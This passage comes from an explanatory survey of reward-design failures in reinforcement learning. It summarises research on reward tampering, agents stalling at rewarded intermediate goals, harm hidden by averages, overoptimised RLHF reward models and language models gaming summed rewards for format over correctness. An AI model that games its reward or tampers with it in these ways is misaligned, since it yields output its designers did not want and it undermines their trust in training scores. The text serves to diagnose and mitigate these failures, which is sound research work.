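Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss of reward with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent takes the long route and gets 1. That is a tenth of the ordinary agent's measured reward, but if pushing someone into the river carried a penalty of 11, this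 agent would still score 1 and the ordinary agent would score −1.

The agent may still use a change it didn't seek. In a version where the agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short way. Its average measured reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty.

The objective needs more causal knowledge than ordinary training does. Suppose a robot's next position affects both a delicate sensor and the deliveries that count towards its task goal. The calculation needs the deliveries that follow from the position the robot actually reaches, and the state the sensor would have been in if the robot had taken its default action. No trial can put the robot in both positions, so experiments alone can't generally identify the effect over more than one time step. A simulator can identify it by replaying the same random events with the default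 action, if its model of the environment is right.

When a full replay isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze that state at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to one of these choices. For example, one remedy for reward tampering is to evaluate future states with the current reward function, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

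Another test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked used the system more. The designers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the delicate state slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

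Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens the preference whether or not the system has an incentive to strengthen it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing the state is unlikely to damage it. A single example of damage can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that one is stable. A designer should record the delicate state during training and compare it with its course under the default policy. If the same harmful drift appears in both, the designer has to change the environment or penalise the drift directly.

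### When the reward is for a means to an end

Even without tampering, the agent may earn a secondary reward without producing what the designer wants, by reaching a genuine intermediate goal and stopping there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward can cause this.

The model has three states. The reward is 0 per step in the common state, $-1$ in the intermediate goal, and $M$ in the final goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the intermediate goal with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the final goal, which always returns it to the common state.

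With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always tries to move takes 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ per round, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that stays at the intermediate goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the designer gives the agent 1 for each step at the intermediate goal, instead of charging it 1.

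| Behaviour | Reward per step as trained | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the intermediate goal | 1 | −1 |

The agent stays, even though the reward at the final goal is 20 times as large, because each visit there means another long wait. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate goal would also make it stay. The result depends on the wait. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/15, moving on would yield 1.24 per step as trained, so a reward of 1 would not be enough to make the agent stay.

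Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the trained reward mixes the true reward with the value of a state. This value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. For any fixed minimum share of value in the mixture, the agent gets the worst possible average if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the example, a share of just over 6 per cent is enough.

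The mixing can happen unintentionally. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next, while the learning method assumes that they judge only what they see. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under one model of such choices, comparing single steps produces a reward that differs from the value only by a constant. They cite a real case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward had to cross a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

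They expect this failure where the agent can't often visit the states with high reward and can stay in a state that has high value but earns well below the average. Their theorem covers only the three-state model, so for larger environments this is a conjecture supported by examples.

To tell whether a secondary outcome is an intermediate goal, the designer can ask whether they would still want it if it stopped helping with anything else. They would still want a clear fire door, since people may need it at any time. Hanabi's 5 Save convention is an intermediate goal because its purpose is to raise the team's score, and so is a robot's presence at a loading bay if the designer wants it there only to collect goods.

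An intermediate goal is most risky when the agent has to leave it to finish the task. A reward for each minute at the loading bay could keep the robot there all day. The fixed landmark in the navigation game is less risky, because an agent that stays on it is also helping to cover the landmarks. To detect the problem, the designer can record how long the agent spends at the intermediate goal and how often it then finishes the task. If the agent spends more time there but doesn't finish more often, it may be staying for the reward.

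For an intermediate goal, potential-based shaping is a good remedy. Without discounting, an agent gets no shaping reward for standing still, and shaping does not reduce the task reward once training has found an optimal policy. Removing the intermediate reward is also safe, but the agent may take longer to learn.

### Harm that an average hides

When the outcome is measured across people, a policy can improve the average while making some of them worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it is worse than medication for half the patients. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

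They define the harm rate of an action $a$, relative to a reference action $a'$, as

$$HR(x; a, a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\big).$$

This is the proportion of people with characteristics $x$ for whom $a$ gives a worse outcome than $a'$ would have given. The method for limiting it has two stages. First, the program estimates the harm rate for each record in the data and subtracts a penalty from the outcome:

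$$R(a) = Y(a) - \beta\,HR(x; a, a').$$

It then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. At the later point in the example, the outcome averages 3 per patient for surgery and 2.75 for medication. With medication as the reference, any $\beta$ above 0.5 makes medication the better choice.

Estimating the harm rate is difficult because nobody can observe the same patient with and without surgery at the same moment. Even a perfect randomised trial reveals only how outcomes are distributed under each treatment. Li, Wu and Shi therefore assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two possible outcomes, as well as assuming that the data record every confounder. If the outcomes are normally distributed with means $r(a)$ and $r(a')$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$, the harm rate is

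$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The choice of $\rho$ can greatly affect the harm rate. Suppose outcomes average 6 with surgery and 5 with medication, both with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24 per cent if $\rho = 0$, 16 per cent if $\rho = 0.5$, and zero if $\rho = 1$, because surgery then improves every patient's outcome by exactly 1. The same trial data fit all three values of $\rho$, and Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values.

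They applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. These are the estimates with $\rho = 0$.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate | Outcome lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 26.8% | |
| $\beta = 3$ | 5.324 | 12.2% | 12% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 5.112 | 8.1% | 16% |
| $\beta = 7$ | 5.095 | 6.5% | 16% |

Across all the settings tested, the method cut the harm rate by 51 to 76 per cent and lowered the outcome by 6 to 19 per cent. The paper calls the outcomes comparable, but a 19 per cent loss could matter to patients. The estimated harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is 26.8 per cent at every value of $\rho$, although the formula makes it depend on $\rho$. This suggests that the experiments varied $\rho$ in training but not in the evaluation, in which case the results don't show how uncertain the harm rates are.

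The definition covers only the immediate outcome at each step, so it would miss a treatment that helps this month and does damage next year. It also treats other people's behaviour as fixed. If a designer slows one car down to improve traffic at a junction, the drivers this delays may change their routes and delay others. In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same traffic with and without the intervention, let everybody adapt, and compare each driver's journey time. This shows individual harm without assuming a value for $\rho$, as long as the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

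### Pushing a summed reward too far

Even a measure that works well at first can fail when training optimises it far enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

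They first trained on each reward separately and judged the replies by an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. This average rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the turning point a proxy point. When they fitted a surface to the results for both rewards, its peak was not at the two separate proxy points. They attribute this to correlation between the rewards. A designer therefore can't find a safe limit for each reward on its own and assume that the limits still hold when the rewards are added together.

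To remedy this, they find the limits jointly and train each reward only up to its limit, using weights that adjust during training. Finding the limits takes either several training runs or a search within one run, and both require an independent measure of quality. They report that the method improved the evaluation scores. According to *PIRA* (2025), constraints of this type reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards but often keep the model from learning as much as it could.

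*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a sum of rewards can mislead even when each reward is valid. A language model's total reward rose while the accuracy of its answers fell, because its rewards for format and length were approaching their maximum. A fixed sum gives the same score to a correct answer in the wrong format ($1 + 0$) and a wrong answer in the right format ($0 + 1$). If format is easier to learn, training may favour it over correctness.

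*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that searches for information. Training it on a weighted sum improved its use of evidence, costs and redundancy, but fewer of its answers exactly matched the correct ones, even though the training score looked good throughout.

This could also happen to a targeted agent, since moving towards a landmark is easier to learn than coordinating with two teammates. Recording the two returns separately would reveal this, but detecting a faulty measure of the secondary outcome would require an independent check, such as inspecting the door.

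*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes learning a separate policy for each reward and combining them, with a penalty that grows large whenever any one reward is low. Perfect formatting could then no longer make up for a wrong answer. The same rule could lower a team's task reward if it ruled out the best task solution because that solution did badly on the secondary outcome, so it suits a secondary outcome that the designer considers essential.

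The risk also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses agents that maximise a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic outcomes by the designer's true preferences, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This result assumes that optimising an unrelated score would be far worse than acting at random. That is plausible for an agent that can rearrange much of its environment, but not for one that chooses between two sides of a corridor. A weak robot may never discover that it can cover the sensor, so a designer who replaces it with a more capable one should inspect the door again, even if the reward hasn't changed.
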